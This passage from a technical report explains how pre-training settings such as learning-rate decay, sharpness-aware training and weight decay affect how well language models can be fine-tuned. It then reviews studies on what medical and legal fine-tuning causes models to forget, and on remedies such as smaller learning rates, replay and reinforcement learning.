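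Springer and colleagues' controlled runs are evidence that learning-rate decay is not the only cause of fragility. All of them ended at a learning rate of zero, so a difference in the final rate can't explain why the longer-trained models were more fragile. But if the schedule stretches with the run, a longer run also spends more steps at low rates, so these experiments may not fully separate the effect of decay from that of longer training. Watts and colleagues also saw small models become more fragile when trained on more text, but they had used lower peak learning rates for the longer runs. For their 60-million-parameter model, the peak fell from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion.

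Rofin and colleagues tried to test directly whether lowering the learning rate raises sharpness, but the test did not work. They took a late SmolLM3 checkpoint and trained two copies for another 2,000 steps, keeping the learning rate constant in one and lowering it to zero over the last 1,000 steps in the other. Sharpness followed about the same path in both copies and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that 2,000 steps were too few, or that switching to a different collection of text affected the result, and they say they cannot claim causality. The evidence for SmolLM3 and Apertus is only that sharpness rose as the learning rate fell.

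### Keeping the learning rate constant

A better test is to train several models on the same text and change only the learning-rate schedule. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. After a short warm-up, one model of each size kept a constant learning rate to the end of pre-training. Six others followed schedules that lowered it to a tenth of its peak or to zero.

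They then instruction-tuned every model on the same data, trying a range of learning rates for each. They scored the tuned models on AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods), and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects).

The 8-billion-parameter model with the constant rate had a pre-training loss of 2.119, compared with 1.992 for the best of the others. Its perplexity was therefore about 14 per cent higher, which is a large increase for a builder to accept. But after instruction tuning it had the highest average score, 55.0 compared with 53.9 for the runner-up.

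The same reversal occurred in all six settings tested. Three of these included mid-training, an extra stage between pre-training and instruction tuning that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. Each figure in the table compares the constant-rate model with the best decayed model on that measure, so the decayed model can differ between columns.

| Parameters and training text | Loss before tuning (higher is worse) | Benchmark average before tuning | Benchmark average after tuning |
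|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 350 billion tokens | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion, 500 billion tokens | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens plus mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

These gains are small, and Yano and colleagues give no margins of error, so the consistent pattern is more convincing than any single row.

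The averages also hide differences between tests. Without mid-training, the constant-rate 8-billion-parameter model beat the runner-up by 1.3 points on AlpacaEval and 1.9 on TruthfulQA, but on MMLU it was 0.1 behind the runner-up and 1 point behind another of the decayed models. The MMLU results count slightly against the curvature explanation, which is about keeping old abilities and would lead us to expect an advantage in general knowledge. The constant-rate model may have started with less knowledge and lost less of it, but Yano and colleagues do not report MMLU scores from before instruction tuning.

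With mid-training, the differences were larger. The constant-rate model scored 54.7 on school mathematics, compared with 47.3 for the decayed model with the highest average score. But it scored 42.9 on MMLU, compared with the decayed model's 49.5, and was more than five points behind on AlpacaEval. A user who needed broad knowledge would have been better off with the decayed model, despite its lower average.

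Yano and colleagues also measured sharpness in the 1-billion-parameter models, as the sum of the curvatures over all weights. It was two to three times as high in the models whose learning rates had decayed. Only the schedule differed between the models, so this is much stronger evidence than the timing in SmolLM3 that decay increases sharpness. It is less clear that sharpness is why those models did worse after tuning. The correlation between sharpness and performance after tuning was −0.71, but it is based on only a handful of schedules, and a schedule can also change other things about a model.

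A constant rate needs no extra computation. The cost is in the base model, and every user who doesn't fine-tune has to bear it.

### Training the model to tolerate changes

Watts and colleagues tried to reduce sharpness more directly, using sharpness-aware minimisation. Ordinary training calculates the slope of the loss at the current weights and takes a step downhill. This method first moves the weights a short distance uphill and calculates the slope there, then returns to the original weights and takes its step using that slope. In effect, it trains the model to have a low loss even after a small harmful change to its weights.

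The formula from earlier shows why sharpness-aware training favours flat valleys. Take two equally deep valleys with curvatures of 10 and 2. Moving the weights a distance of 0.05 from the bottom raises the loss by 0.0125 in the first valley and by 0.0025 in the second. The ordinary training objective is the same at the bottom of both valleys, but the sharpness-aware objective is lower in the second because it includes this increase.

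Watts and colleagues ran more than 80 pre-training runs on models with 20 to 150 million parameters, followed by about 3,500 fine-tuning runs on code, mathematics, instructions and text about music. They compared models that had learned the new task equally well, since a model that learns little usually forgets little too. In a 60-million-parameter model pre-trained on 192 billion tokens, learning to write code raised the pre-training loss by about 0.5 after ordinary pre-training but only 0.1 after sharpness-aware pre-training, an 80 per cent reduction in forgetting.

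The gap was smallest for instruction data, probably because that data resembled the pre-training text more closely. The gap remained between base models with the same pre-training loss, so the method was not just slowing training down. Curvature in the direction that fine-tuning had moved the weights was also lower in the sharpness-aware models, as the formula requires.

Simpler changes to the learning rate also helped. A higher peak rate reduced forgetting, even when it made the base model worse, and so did a shorter decay period. The base model had its lowest loss when decay took up the last 20 per cent of training, but the best combination of learning and forgetting came from 5 per cent, the shortest period tested. This fits with what Yano and colleagues found.

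Sharpness-aware training calculates the gradient twice at each step, which roughly doubles the compute required. Watts and colleagues therefore used it only while the learning rate was falling, which kept much of the benefit. For a larger test, they took an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion, once in the ordinary way and once with the sharpness-aware method. Doubling the compute for those last 50 billion tokens adds only about 1 per cent to the whole run.

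Before fine-tuning, the sharpness-aware model averaged 42.9 on ten benchmarks, and the ordinary model averaged 43.2. After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems with worked answers, the sharpness-aware model lost 31 per cent less of its benchmark performance than the ordinary one. It lost 22 per cent less with a second mathematics dataset and 35 per cent less with instruction data. The result for the music dataset is unclear, because Watts and colleagues write in their conclusion that the method did not reduce forgetting there but elsewhere describe gains on all four datasets.

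The method also helped when the models were compressed without fine-tuning. Storing each weight in 4 bits lowered the ordinary model's average from 43.2 to 38.9, while the sharpness-aware model ended at 40.6. Most of the advantage came from one school mathematics test, on which the ordinary model fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the sharpness-aware model from 42.5 to 35.2. This matters to builders because compressed copies are common.

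### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay (distinct from learning-rate decay) shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The fraction removed is the learning rate times a setting that builders usually leave at 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.0004, each step removes 0.004 per cent of a weight, or 0.04 per cent if the setting is 1.0. The gradient counteracts this shrinkage in useful weights, so those that training rarely reinforces shrink the most.

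Han and colleagues varied this setting in Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including medical exam questions and biomedical research. The trade-off between base and fine-tuned performance was clearest in an OLMo-2-1B model that they trained on 210 billion tokens, or 140 tokens per parameter.

| Weight decay | Loss before fine-tuning | Average accuracy on five benchmarks before fine-tuning | Rank after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks |
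|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 61% | 3 |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% | 1 |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% | 2 |

Raising the setting from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the loss by only 0.012 and lowered benchmark scores by about one point, but it produced the best fine-tuned model. Even the model with a setting of 1.0, which was clearly worse before fine-tuning, did better afterwards than the one with the usual setting.

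With only 20 tokens per parameter, the conflict between base and fine-tuned performance was much smaller. A setting of 1.0 gave the best fine-tuned models, and before fine-tuning these models matched or slightly beat the benchmark scores of models with the default setting. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, 1.0 also gave the lowest pre-training loss of the three values tested. The conflict therefore seems to appear mainly with longer training, which developers now use for most small models.

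The result doesn't seem to depend on one particular way of fine-tuning. Han and colleagues took four of the OLMo-2 models pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter and fine-tuned them on two mathematics datasets, using 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Across these 216 runs, the models pre-trained with stronger weight decay generally did better.

Curvature may not be the reason. Han and colleagues did not measure it and suggest other explanations. In models with stronger weight decay, a simple classifier could identify the topic or mood of a text more accurately from the model's internal representations, which may give fine-tuning a better starting point. These models also overfitted their training text less. Han and colleagues describe these explanations as correlational, but the effect of weight decay itself is causal, because they changed nothing else in pre-training.

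Han and colleagues mostly measured how well models learned a new task. When they also tested the models' old abilities, they found that the more adaptable models sometimes lost more of them. Stronger weight decay doesn't make a training run more expensive, but the builder has to choose it before pre-training starts.

### Mixing later data into pre-training

The builder can also choose when the model sees a particular kind of data. In the music and chemistry experiment by Feng and colleagues, the models that kept more of their musical ability had also seen more music text overall, and that alone might explain why they kept more.

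The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which every model saw the same music text once. Some saw all of it during pre-training, some saw all of it in a separate stage afterward, and the rest saw some in each. The more music text a model saw during pre-training, the worse it was at music before the chemistry stage, but the models that had seen some of it early retained more after that stage. A builder who tested only the model it was about to release would have saved all the music text for the separate stage, even though this reduced retention.

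Feng and colleagues explain this with a two-layer network like the one Springer and colleagues analysed. In Feng's network, some features are useful only for music, while others are shared with general text and chemistry. If music makes up a share α of pre-training, a music feature of strength β has an effective strength of αβ. Suppose pre-training lasts long enough for the network to learn features with an effective strength above 0.8. It would learn a music feature of strength 20 if music made up 5 per cent of the text, giving an effective strength of 1, but not if music made up 2 per cent, giving 0.4.

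In this network, a feature that is completely missing when the music stage begins stays missing. If the music features are missing, the music stage has to alter shared features, and the chemistry stage then alters them again, which undoes what the model learned about music. If pre-training has already created separate music features, the music stage can strengthen them, and the chemistry stage does not change them.

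The results with 1-billion-parameter models were mostly similar, except when the middle stage taught instruction following with the FLAN dataset. In that case, early exposure did not noticeably improve the balance between keeping that skill and learning the next task. It did help with Tülu 3, a more recent instruction dataset.

For a larger model, Feng and colleagues have only indirect evidence. They fine-tuned the instruction-trained version of OLMo-2-7B on chemistry and measured how much it forgot of 50,000 instruction examples. It forgot about a quarter as much of the examples that its base model already predicted well as it did of the others, even among examples that the instruction-trained model handled equally well. They did not control what the base model had seen, so something other than earlier exposure could have made those examples easier to retain.

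Early exposure takes little computation, but the builder must have the later data ready before pre-training ends. It also protects only the abilities the builder thought to include data for. A builder could use it for instruction following, but not for a hospital's private ward notes.

### Why a builder might still prefer the stronger base model

A model released with a loss 0.127 higher than necessary will look worse in comparisons of base models. The benefit appears later, in other people's products, and few of those people will know that a pre-training setting contributed to it. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 were both trained with a learning rate that fell to a tenth of its peak, as is common practice. Han and colleagues add that different teams often handle pre-training and the later stages, sometimes at different times. A pre-training team that has to hand over its best model will naturally choose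 the one with the lowest loss.

There are also good technical reasons to be cautious. Many users never change the weights, so a weaker base model gives them worse results. Users who fine-tune only slightly may not benefit either, as in the example where the sharper model was still ahead after a small change. Weight decay also affects the stability and speed of training, so the best value for fine-tuning may make training slower or less stable. Han and colleagues accept that for very large models or very long training, a markedly lower loss may be worth more than better adaptability.

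The largest model in any of the controlled comparisons had 8 billion parameters, and its gain was about one point. A company planning a far larger run would trade a certain improvement in its base model for an uncertain one after fine-tuning. Testing this first at full size would mean paying for pre-training twice.

### Choosing a base model by its fine-tuned results

Yano and colleagues describe the usual procedure as two separate choices. The developer picks the pre-trained model with the best score, then looks for the best way to fine-tune that one model. They propose choosing the pre-trained model and the fine-tuning together, according to the final result. This is straightforward if the developer does both jobs and knows the task. A builder whose users do the fine-tuning needs a set of trial tasks to stand in for the real uses, and could choose the base model b that maximises

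average over trial tasks i of [best result over settings s of Qᵢ(Fᵢ,ₛ(b))].

This is the builder's ideal from the start of the report, with trial tasks in place of the unknown uses. The search over settings s matters because different base models fine-tune best with different settings. In Yano and colleagues' first 1-billion-parameter experiment, the best fine-tuning learning rate for the model trained at a constant learning rate was three times the best one for the other models.

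The result Qᵢ should include what the model forgets as well as what it learns. To compare the two fairly, Watts and colleagues find the lowest new-task loss that each candidate can reach and use the highest of these as a common target. If three candidates can get down to 1.10, 1.15 and 1.20, the target is 1.20, which all of them can meet. They then record the least forgetting for each candidate among the fine-tuning runs that met the target.

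Fine-tuning takes little compute compared with pre-training. Watts and colleagues list 43 learning rates and five datasets for their small models, with at most 10 million tokens per run. Trying every combination on one model would take about 1.8 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the 192 billion used to pre-train the longest-trained 60-million-parameter model. Most of the compute goes into producing several base models to compare.

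A builder can reduce that expense by varying only the end of pre-training. From one late checkpoint, it could train one version with the usual learning-rate decay, one with a short decay, one with a constant learning rate and one with sharpness-aware steps. If each version were trained on 50 billion tokens after a shared 4 trillion, as in the OLMo-2-1B experiment, every extra version would add between 1 and 3 per cent to the total. Weight decay is harder to test this way, because Han and colleagues applied it throughout pre-training. A builder would have to test it on smaller models, and the result might not carry over to larger ones.

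Choosing trial tasks is harder because the builder doesn't know what the model will be fine-tuned for. The tasks should include material quite unlike the pre-training text, because Watts and colleagues found the largest differences between base models on code and music. Instruction data alone would have missed much of this. The builder could also hold out a few tasks when selecting a model, then check that the chosen model does well on them. Another check is to add noise to the weights or compress them. This doesn't require guessing the later uses, but it also doesn't show how well a model will learn something new.

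A good average over the trial tasks can still include a bad result for one group of users. The builder could give more weight to the worst result, or to uses where mistakes are more dangerous, but fine-tuning experiments can't determine how much weight each user should get.

Yano and colleagues recommend releasing models trained without learning-rate decay for others to fine-tune. A builder can sometimes avoid choosing between the two kinds of model by publishing one of these alongside a decayed version for people who want to use the model as it is. The builder would have to test and maintain two models, but the hospital and the law firm could each try both on their own data.

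## What medical and legal fine-tuning loses, and how to keep it

A hospital or law firm usually takes an existing base model and decides only how to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning normally makes the model better at the task in the training data. Its effect on other abilities varies widely, and the model can lose some that the specialist work depends on.

### Three small models in medicine, law and finance

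In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-trained models: TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 1B (1.2 billion) and Gemma-2 2B (2.6 billion). The medical data consisted of 9,502 questions, some from American licensing exams and some about research papers. The legal data consisted of 15,000 examples of picking the correct holding of a court case and finding clauses in contracts. Another 15,000 examples covered financial questions and the sentiment of financial news. Paramkusham trained LoRA adapters amounting to less than half a per cent of each model's parameters and repeated every run with three random seeds. The study has 216 runs in total, including tests of deliberately spoiled data and of three methods meant to preserve safety.

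The main test of reliability was TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common falsehoods. In the version Paramkusham used, the model assigns a probability to each answer in a list of true and false ones, and its score is the true answers' share of the total. A model that gives the true answers a total probability of 0.03 and the false ones 0.02 scores 60 per cent. Paramkusham calls this factual calibration, but calibration usually means that a model is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident. This test doesn't measure that directly.

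| Model | TruthfulQA score before fine-tuning | Change after medicine | Change after law | Change after finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 37.4 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.4 | −2.6 | +2.2 | +2.1 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 53.1 | −6.9 | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The average change, including the runs on spoiled data, was only −1.7 points, but that average doesn't represent any of the models well. Gemma lost more than a tenth of its score in medicine and finance, while Llama improved in law and finance. A builder who tested one model in one domain could therefore have found either a large loss or a gain.

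Gemma could still be the right choice despite its large loss. After medical fine-tuning it scored 46.2, compared with 40.8 for Llama and 36.7 for TinyLlama. A hospital that cared about this test would want to compare the final scores rather than the size of the drop.

It's not clear why fine-tuning on legal texts did so little harm. The texts are long, and training used at most 512 tokens per example, so the models may have seen only part of many contracts. Bad data doesn't seem to explain the losses. When Paramkusham added misleading statements to about 60 per cent of the training examples, scores stayed within about one point of those with clean data, so a hospital can't count on preventing the loss by cleaning its records.

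The smaller changes in the table may not be reliable, because Paramkusham ran no formal significance tests. One of the three Llama runs in medicine also used different memory settings and scored below the other two. Without that run, Llama's score would drop by about 1.9 points instead of 2.6.

TruthfulQA is also a poor measure of abilities such as arithmetic or following instructions, where the losses can be much larger. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning lowered general ability scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points. In one case, the share of correct mathematics answers rose from 40.6 to 65.0 per cent, but the model stopped following instructions about answer format.

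Losing general skills can matter even to a user who only wants a specialist, because specialist work often requires them. *More Than Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) uses legal calculation as its example. To work out what a client is owed, a model needs the legal rule, which it can learn from the law firm's data, and arithmetic, which it learned earlier. If fine-tuning teaches the rule but damages the arithmetic, the client still gets the wrong figure.

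### Why a specialist can fail on unfamiliar cases

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at the task it has just learned, if the new cases differ enough from the training data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this happens in a simple network. Here is an invented example to illustrate the argument.

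Suppose a network calculates a risk score from two features, one it detects in adult patients and one it detects in children. Pre-training has given each feature a strength of 3. The network multiplies whichever feature is present by a new output weight, which starts at 0. The correct score is 20 for both adults and children, but a hospital's fine-tuning data include only adults.

If the hospital trains only the output weight, that weight settles at 20/3, or about 6.67. The score for adults is then 20/3 × 3 = 20. Children also get a score of 20, although the fine-tuning data included no children.

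Full fine-tuning changes the adult feature and the output weight together. When the steps are very small, the square of the adult feature minus the square of the output weight stays at its starting value, 3² − 0² = 9. Training stops once the product of the feature and the weight reaches 20, which happens when the feature is 5 and the weight is 4, since 5 × 4 = 20 and 5² − 4² = 9. No example used the child feature, so it is still 3, and children get a score of 4 × 3 = 12.

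The model would get a perfect score on a test on adults. Stopping the training early wouldn't help, because the output weight rises from 0 to 4 during training, so the score for children never gets above 12. Fine-tuning changes the features that the fine-tuning data use and leaves the others unchanged, which Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion.

The same pattern appeared in real image classifiers, tested on ten pairs of datasets in which the second dataset differed from the first. Compared with training only the output layer, full fine-tuning raised average accuracy on familiar images from 83 to 85 per cent but lowered it on unfamiliar ones from 66 to 59 per cent.

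Their remedy is to train the output layer first and then the whole network. In the hospital example, the output weight would already be 6.67 when full fine-tuning began, leaving no error to correct, so the adult feature would stay at 3. In the real classifiers, this two-step method beat ordinary full fine-tuning by about 1 percentage point on familiar images and 10 on unfamiliar ones. Training the one layer first adds little computation.

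Full fine-tuning did better on new cases when the pre-trained features were poor or when the new images closely resembled the old ones. The remedy doesn't directly apply to a language model that drafts text, because such a model already has a trained output layer. But a hospital that fine-tunes a model only on data from adult wards still has no training examples to adjust how the model handles children to match the other changes.

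A short fine-tuning run can also understate how well a model will perform in other domains after more training. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, a 2026 ICML paper, examined models fine-tuned on long worked solutions. Their performance in other domains fell at first, then recovered and improved with more training. The outcome depended on the quality of the solutions and the ability of the base model.

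### When medical pre-training is worse than general pre-training

A hospital might try to avoid these problems by choosing a base model trained on plenty of medical data. *From pre-training to downstream performance* (Krones, 2026) found that this can backfire if the medical data are the wrong kind.

Krones started with a small image model pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and continued its pre-training on 100,000 images of one medical type. Krones then fine-tuned each version five times on about 75,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The table shows the average AUC for five diseases. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

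| Extra pre-training after ImageNet | NIH X-rays | Vietnam | Spain | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.873 | 0.725 |
| Retina scans | 0.802 | 0.773 | 0.877 | 0.723 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.797 | 0.770 | 0.872 | 0.719 |
| Chest X-rays from another source | 0.820 | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.749 |

Extra training on chest CT scans gave slightly worse results than no extra training at all, even though CT scans show the same organs as chest X-rays. The gap was largest on the Vietnamese images, though results there also varied more between runs. Several of the other gaps are too small to be meaningful, and retina scans were slightly ahead on the Spanish images. The benefit of extra training on matching X-rays is much clearer.

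Krones suggests that the model may have forgotten what it learned from ImageNet, and the other runs in the study fit that explanation. On the NIH images, ImageNet pre-training alone raised the AUC from 0.677 to 0.805. But among models trained for 1,000 passes through the CT images, those that had started from ImageNet scored 0.797, almost the same as the 0.795 for those that had started from random weights.

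Pre-training on data that matched the task wasn't enough by itself. A model pre-trained from scratch on labelled chest X-rays reached only 0.767, lower than the model pre-trained only on everyday photographs. For a hospital choosing between base models, a "medical" label is therefore weak evidence that a model will do better.

### New facts and false statements

A hospital's records contain facts that are not in any base model's training data, such as which consultant runs which clinic. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning teaches models new facts poorly and makes them more likely to hallucinate.

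"Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?" (Gekhman et al., 2024) fine-tuned a model on questions it had to answer from memory and varied how many of the examples contained facts the model didn't already know. The model learned those examples much more slowly than the ones that agreed with its existing knowledge. As it learned more of them, its false answers to questions about other things increased roughly linearly.

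One common explanation is that the model learns a habit along with the fact. When the hospital trains the model to answer "Dr Okafor" to a question it has no basis for answering, the model also learns to give a name confidently when it doesn't know one.

Two later results, described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), support something like this. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, it imitates the answers attached to unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that newly learned names become more likely even in unrelated contexts, so Dr Okafor might appear in answers about other clinics.

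The same 2025 paper points out that earlier studies mostly tested answers from memory and mixed different kinds of facts, which makes it hard to tell where the danger is greatest. Discharge summaries are somewhat different, because the ward notes supply the facts. The riskier examples are probably those in which a doctor wrote something into the summary that isn't in the notes, since these would train the model to add details it has no source for.

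Since models learn unfamiliar facts slowly, a shorter training run should do less of this damage. It would also teach fewer of the facts.

### Using a smaller learning rate

The learning rate is the easiest thing for a hospital to change. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that many reports of severe forgetting result from setting it too high.

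They fine-tuned instruction-trained models on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 patient notes with worked solutions to questions such as what a patient's stroke risk score is. They measured general ability as the average score on three tests covering school mathematics, programming and following instructions. The table's larger learning rate, 0.000005, is five times the smaller one.

| Model | MedCalc, smaller rate | MedCalc, larger rate | General ability, smaller rate | General ability, larger rate |
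|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |

On average, the larger rate gained 2.4 points on the medical task and lost 31 points of general ability. For Gemma3-4B, it was worse on both.

Lin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. For a fixed improvement Δ on the new task, they prove under certain assumptions that the damage to old abilities is at most

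k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ,

where λ is the size of each step and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. If Δ is 1, k₁ is 0.1 and k₂ is 0.5, the limit is 0.35 for steps of 0.5 and 0.15 for steps of 0.1. However small the steps get, the limit doesn't fall below 0.1. This fits the experiments, in which a small rate greatly reduced forgetting but sometimes left a little.

The safe step size also depends on how many tokens in each example the model finds very unlikely. In the theory, it shrinks with the square root of that number, so four times as many such tokens halve the safe step. When Lin and colleagues trained models to sort shopping results using only the final labels, without written reasoning, the larger learning rate did about as well as the smaller one.

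That led them to a second method, token-adaptive loss reweighting, which gives unlikely tokens less influence. It multiplies each token's loss by p^(1/τ), where p is the model's probability for that token and τ is a setting that changes during training. If τ is 1, a token with probability 0.9 has an ordinary loss of 0.105 and a weighted loss of 0.095. For a token with probability 0.01, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.046. The unlikely token's loss is 44 times the likely token's before weighting and about half of it afterward.

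At the larger learning rate, reweighting raised average general ability from 38 to 50 and lowered the medical score by less than 2 points. Using the smaller rate without reweighting gave a general ability of 69, with a medical score only about 1 point lower than reweighting achieved. Reweighting also involves a trade-off, because it gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns a low probability, and these often contain the medical knowledge. In one MedCalc example, such a token was the conversion factor for an opioid dose, which a hospital would want the model to learn. The weight on a token rises as its probability does.

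*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) tries to avoid this by keeping every token's weight the same and instead lowering the learning rate on difficult batches. The rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch's loss, so a batch with a loss of 4 gets half the rate of a batch with a loss of 1.

Reweighting does not always prevent forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that it prevented forgetting for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on one dataset, but did not preserve the model's coding ability on a biomedical one and did not prevent forgetting in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. LoRA limited forgetting more reliably, but the model learned less. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, LoRA cut the loss in instruction following from 14.9 points to 4.8,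 but the score on the new material was 35.6 instead of 40.9.

LoRA does much worse than that in Lin and colleagues' own results, with an average medical score of 18 at the smaller learning rate. The comparison is probably unfair, because the adapters may hardly have learned anything at the rates Lin and colleagues used. Paramkusham trained LoRA adapters at a rate 200 times higher.

The researchers tested models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on two main tasks. They offer no rule for choosing the rate in advance, so a hospital would have to try several.

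### Mixing general text back in

Another approach is replay, which mixes data like that from earlier training into the fine-tuning data. People normally use it to protect old abilities. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that it can also help with the new task, although people normally expect it to slow new learning.

They pre-trained models with 150 million parameters on general web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. In each case, some amount of replay lowered the loss on the new task. They measured the benefit as data efficiency, or how many times as much new-task data ordinary fine-tuning would need to do equally well. It ranged from 1.09 for code to 1.87 for instructions. At 1.87, ordinary fine-tuning would need about 7.5 million tokens to match replay with 4 million.

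Replay helped most when pre-training had included little or none of the new kind of data. When Kotha and Liang moved three-quarters of the new-task data into pre-training, replay stopped helping and sometimes did harm. Private ward notes are likely to be rare in any model's pre-training data, so replay is more likely to help a hospital that fine-tunes on them.

A substitute for the original pre-training text may be good enough. Meta has not released the data behind Llama 3.1 8B, so when Kotha and Liang trained it on Basque, they mixed in a public web collection. Accuracy on Basque questions was 2 per cent higher than with training on Basque alone. When they taught the instruction-trained version to navigate websites, they mixed in public instruction data and gained up to 4.5 per cent.

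These experiments measured performance on the new task, so they don't show how much general ability replay preserved. *Finetune Once* (2025) reports that mixing often preserves general ability, which fits Patil and colleagues' results with OLMo-1B.

The kind of data matters, though. One of Paramkusham's safety methods added up to 5,000 general assistant replies to the training data. Gemma and Llama did no better on TruthfulQA than with ordinary fine-tuning, and slightly worse on average. In law and finance, those runs also used more than four times as much specialist data, so they don't isolate the effect of replay.

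The main drawback is the extra computation. If half of the steps use general text, training takes twice as many steps. The best proportion also differs between domains, so the hospital has to search for it. Trying one, two, three, four and five parts of general text to each part of its own data means processing 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 20 times the hospital's dataset. With 5,000 summaries, that is a manageable 100,000 examples for each pass through the data, but for a large legal archive it could be too much.

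### Training on the model's own answers

In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how much each method makes a model forget.

They compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and by training a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm. The reinforcement learning rewarded only success. Because training settings strongly affect forgetting, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. With reinforcement learning, scores on earlier abilities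 barely changed as the new skill improved. Ordinary fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more, especially in mathematics.

For example, suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong answer, C. The base model gives A with probability 0.6, B with 0.1 and C with 0.3. Reinforcement learning discourages C but tends to keep the ratio between A and B, which would lead to about 0.86 for A and 0.14 for B. If the hospital's examples all use B, ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model towards giving B every time. Both methods would produce a model that is always right, but ordinary fine-tuning would change the model far more.

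The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this change. For each answer, we multiply the new probability by the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and add the results. The first model's divergence from the base model is 0.36, and the second's is 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the correct model with the smallest divergence from the base model.

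In their experiments, the divergence on the new task also predicted how much the model forgot about old ones. The best version, which weights the logarithms by the base model's probabilities instead of the fine-tuned model's, explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71 per cent in the language models. How far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well. Even when each weight's movement was scaled by how sensitive the old task is to that weight, which is close to the curvature formula for forgetting, the distance explained only 58 per cent in the image network.

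A simpler method that samples answers from the model and trains only on the correct ones kept old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. Adding examples of wrong answers to avoid didn't help ordinary fine-tuning, so learning from mistakes was not the important part. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), which compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Llama and Qwen models, also traces the difference in forgetting to training on the model's own outputs.

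Lin and colleagues are less convinced that ordinary fine-tuning is at fault. They list *RL's Razor* among the studies whose severe forgetting may be partly due to large learning rates. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a wide range of settings, which weakens the objection, but a direct comparison on MedCalc with a very small learning rate would be more convincing than either paper alone.

The larger obstacle for a hospital is computing the reward. A computer can check a stroke risk score against the right answer, but can't easily check whether a discharge summary is complete. Generating many answers also makes training expensive. And the base model has to produce a good answer at least occasionally, or there is nothing to reward. The method is therefore a poor way to teach new facts, such as a new consultant's name, but for the same reason it may avoid some of the false statements that come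 from training on unfamiliar facts.

### Choosing examples that do less damage

A hospital with more training examples than it needs can choose those that improve the model's performance on the medical task without changing much else. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) formulates this choice as an optimisation problem.

Their method needs a small set of target examples showing what the model should learn, and a reference set covering behaviour that should stay the same. It uses the target examples to calculate the weight change that would help most, and the reference set to estimate how much changing the weights in each direction would alter the model's answers. It then looks for the most useful change that keeps the effect on the reference answers within a fixed limit, and selects the training examples that together come closest to producing that change.

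Suppose the weights can move in only two directions. A unit step in the first improves the medical task by 4 and a unit step in the second improves it by 3, but the reference answers are 25 times as sensitive to the first. The best step of length 1 for the medical task alone goes 0.8 in the first direction and 0.6 in the second. The gain is 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5, and the side effect is ½ × (25 × 0.8² + 0.6²), or about 8.2.

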